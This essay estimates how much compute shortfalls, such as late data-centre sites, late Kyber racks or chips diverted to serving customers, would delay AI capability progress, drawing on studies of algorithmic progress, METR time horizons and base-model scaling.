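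More researchers, human or AI, might make up for fewer experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well research labour substitutes for compute, and got opposite answers from two models. They found that it substitutes well in the simpler model, but almost not at all once they allowed for the growing size of experiments at the frontier. They had little data on research compute or wages, so neither result is conclusive.

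Some improvements may also bring their full benefit only in very large runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with older and newer methods and compared how much compute each needed. The biggest improvement came from replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the Transformer, which today's language models use. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Most of the other methods they tested saved about the same proportion of compute at every size, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of 10.

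Gundlach and colleagues then extended these curves to the training runs of 2023, where all the improvements combined would cut the compute needed by a factor of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that reduction came from two changes whose benefit grows with compute: the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters and tokens. The growing benefit of a few old ideas could therefore explain much of the progress that seems to come from new ones, and that progress would slow if compute stopped growing.

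The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. Their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and Ho notes that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues had looked for the same effect in data on published models and found it negligible. Ho also notes that capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily. But producing better data can also take compute, especially when a large model generates text to train a smaller one.

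The formula can allow for this dependence. If 88 per cent of a threefold yearly gain came from growing compute, a smaller system would also lose that part of the gain, and using 2 GW instead of 5 GW would cause a delay of 7 months rather than 4. If all of the gain came from growing compute, the delay would be 7.3 months, the same as with no algorithmic progress. Seven months is therefore a reasonable upper estimate for a single shortfall of this size while compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year.

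### Why a lasting slowdown costs more

Whitfill and colleagues studied what happens when compute growth slows. They measured capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, while compute also grew at a steady rate.

Their model assumes that the growth of experimental compute determines how fast algorithms improve. Growth in the time horizon is then proportional to growth in compute:

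future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

Growth rates here are logarithmic. If compute growth halves, horizon growth also halves, and a milestone that was three years away takes six years to reach. If human researchers are included as a second input, horizon growth falls by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

One estimate bases future compute on OpenAI's 2025 spending forecast, in which growth stays near its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. An AI system that can complete half of month-long tasks would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For a system that can complete 80 per cent of them, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

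One check of the assumption behind the model compared language models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, which keeps the algorithms constant. Time horizon rose with compute along a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes, with some flattening at the top. If that flattening is real, the delays are much longer, and a week-long horizon would slip by seven years instead of two.

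Their dates are less useful now than their reasoning. If progress has sped up as much as METR's review suggests, AI systems may reach a one-month horizon before compute growth slows, in which case the slowdown would not delay that milestone. Their model also assumes that AI researchers cannot keep improving algorithms without more compute. METR expected a milder effect in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), with compute limits slowing the horizon's growth somewhat and extra investment in algorithms making up part of the loss.

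The two assumptions lead to very different delays if compute growth falls from 4.5 to 2.5 times a year. A level of capability that was three years away would arrive after:

algorithms depend on compute: 3 × 1.504 ÷ 0.916 = 4.9 years

algorithms improve threefold regardless: 3 × 2.603 ÷ 2.015 = 3.9 years

The delay is almost two years in one case and less than a year in the other. The source of algorithmic progress therefore matters much more for a lasting slowdown than for a single small run.

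AI could in principle remove the dependence on compute by taking over the research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would keep accelerating without more compute or staff if each extra point on Epoch AI's index raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI. Cunningham and colleagues think that is too high, but even with that gain, the increase since early 2025 would be about 9 per cent per point. They call the calculation very rough and expect the figure to rise.

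### Does progress wait for larger base models?

A base model is what the main training run produces, before post-training. If important new abilities appear only with a much larger base model, a late site could delay them by as long as the site is late. Formulas that assume smooth growth would then underestimate the delay.

GPT-5 is the main evidence against this. It probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but was better at many useful tasks. Epoch AI explains that new post-training methods let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the main training compute. In its illustration, a $20 million main run followed by $2 million of the new post-training matches a $200 million main run followed by $2 million of the older kind. The index also shows no sign of steps, since according to Cunningham and colleagues, scores have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of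 compute across many powers of ten.

GPT-4.5 was less of a failure than its short time in service suggests. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, used Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models to estimate how test scores rise with compute. GPT-4.5, which had ten times GPT-4's compute, scored at or above that trend. But customers were comparing it with smaller models that had better post-training. Josh You of Epoch AI told the news site Transformer that he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*).

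Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University who studies AI scaling, concludes that larger main training runs now contribute about half as much to progress as they did before GPT-4. He thinks their compute has been growing less than threefold a year, down from more than tenfold, and that each tenfold increase brings less practical benefit, possibly because developers have already used the best text. He doesn't expect reinforcement learning to fill the gap. He estimates that matching one of the old steps between GPT generations would take about a million times more reinforcement learning compute. Such an increase was feasible only while reinforcement learning was a tiny share of total compute.

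Nesov replies that growth in the main training run never slowed. He thinks it only seemed to stop in 2023 and 2024 because developers released small models, as they lacked the hardware to serve larger ones cheaply. He considers Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, the first models to combine a much larger main run with full reinforcement learning. He guesses they were trained with 8 to 15 times GPT-4's compute and expects 2 GW systems with Rubin chips to reach about 900 times.

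The two disagree less than this suggests. Ord accepts that the scaling laws, which relate compute to prediction error, may still hold. But he sees the cost of serving large models as part of the reason for the stall, not as evidence that no stall occurred. They differ mostly on how much the next increase will be worth. Better racks make serving cheaper, but that removes only one of the obstacles Ord describes and would not help if the best training text has run out.

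In a comment on *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead*, Nesov suggested estimating the value of size by comparing GPT-4.5 with two smaller 2025 models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, which used 100 to 200 times less compute. After adjusting for the smaller models' greater sparsity and longer training, he put GPT-4.5's advantage in effective compute at 70 to 140 times. All three models use fairly recent algorithms, so the comparison isolates the effect of size better than one with GPT-4 would. But DeepSeek's model, unlike GPT-4.5, had been trained to reason at length, so differences in post-training still affect the result.

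The larger models of 2026 don't show clearly how much model size contributes to new capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues report a test in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview beat human researchers at choosing what to do next in 64 per cent of cases, up from 50 per cent for Claude models of 2025. The improvement may have come from a larger base model, better post-training or both. METR found that faster compute growth did not cause Anthropic's speedup, which is a reason to attribute less of the improvement to size, but size may still have contributed.

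Smooth progress looks more likely than sudden jumps, because developers can improve a smaller model while they wait for a larger one, at least for a year or two. If Ord is right that a given increase in compute helps only half as much as it used to, using 2 GW rather than 5 GW would delay new capabilities by 3 months instead of 4. Usefulness can still jump without a jump in capability, because a small gain in reliability may be enough for companies to start buying a coding agent. A short delay in capability could then postpone a large effect on revenue.

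### Late racks, late sites and diverted compute

The table applies the formula to four possible setbacks, assuming that each year compute grows 4.5-fold and algorithms improve threefold. In the last column, algorithmic progress slows along with compute because experiments shrink too.

| Setback | Shortfall in effective compute | Delay if only the largest run shrinks | Delay if experiments shrink too |
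|---|---|---|---|
| Kyber is late and the developer trains a less sparse model | 2 times | 3 months | Does not apply |
| Hyperion is not ready in mid-2028 | 2.3 times | 4 months | 6 to 7 months |
| All new sites are a year late | 4.5 times | 7 months | 12 months |
| The largest run gets half its planned share because customers need the chips | 2 times | 3 months | 5 to 6 months |

A late rack is the least harmful delay. Kyber's reported slip barely changes the supply of training compute, so a developer loses three months only if it gives up a very sparse model to make serving easier. It could instead keep the sparse model and accept slower reinforcement learning on Rubin racks, which adds about 10 days per 1,000 updates for a 100-trillion-parameter model. On training time alone, the sparse model remains the better choice up to roughly 10,000 updates, though it would also be slower for users.

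Late sites can delay new capabilities more because one cause may affect many of them. If only Hyperion is late, the largest single-site run of mid-2028 falls from 3.4e28 FLOP to about 1.5e28 on Colossus 2. That sets the frontier back by about four months at most if algorithms keep improving at the same pace, and by less if Hyperion opens soon afterwards. A shortage of turbines or transformers that delays every site by a year would also leave less compute for experiments. If the sites then fall further behind each year, compute grows more slowly, and the delays become as long as those in Whitfill and colleagues' forecast.

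Moving compute from training to serving customers is the easiest setback to reverse, since a company can reassign its chips much faster than it can build a site. It also brings in money for more chips. But long customer contracts can make the change hard to undo, and competition gives every developer a reason to put next quarter's sales ahead of a training run that will take most of a year to earn a return. OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-5, releasing a smaller model on time instead of a larger one later. On Ord's view, such a choice may delay new capabilities only slightly, because he expects more of the coming progress to result from letting models think longer when they answer. In that case, a shortage of chips for serving customers would also directly limit capability.
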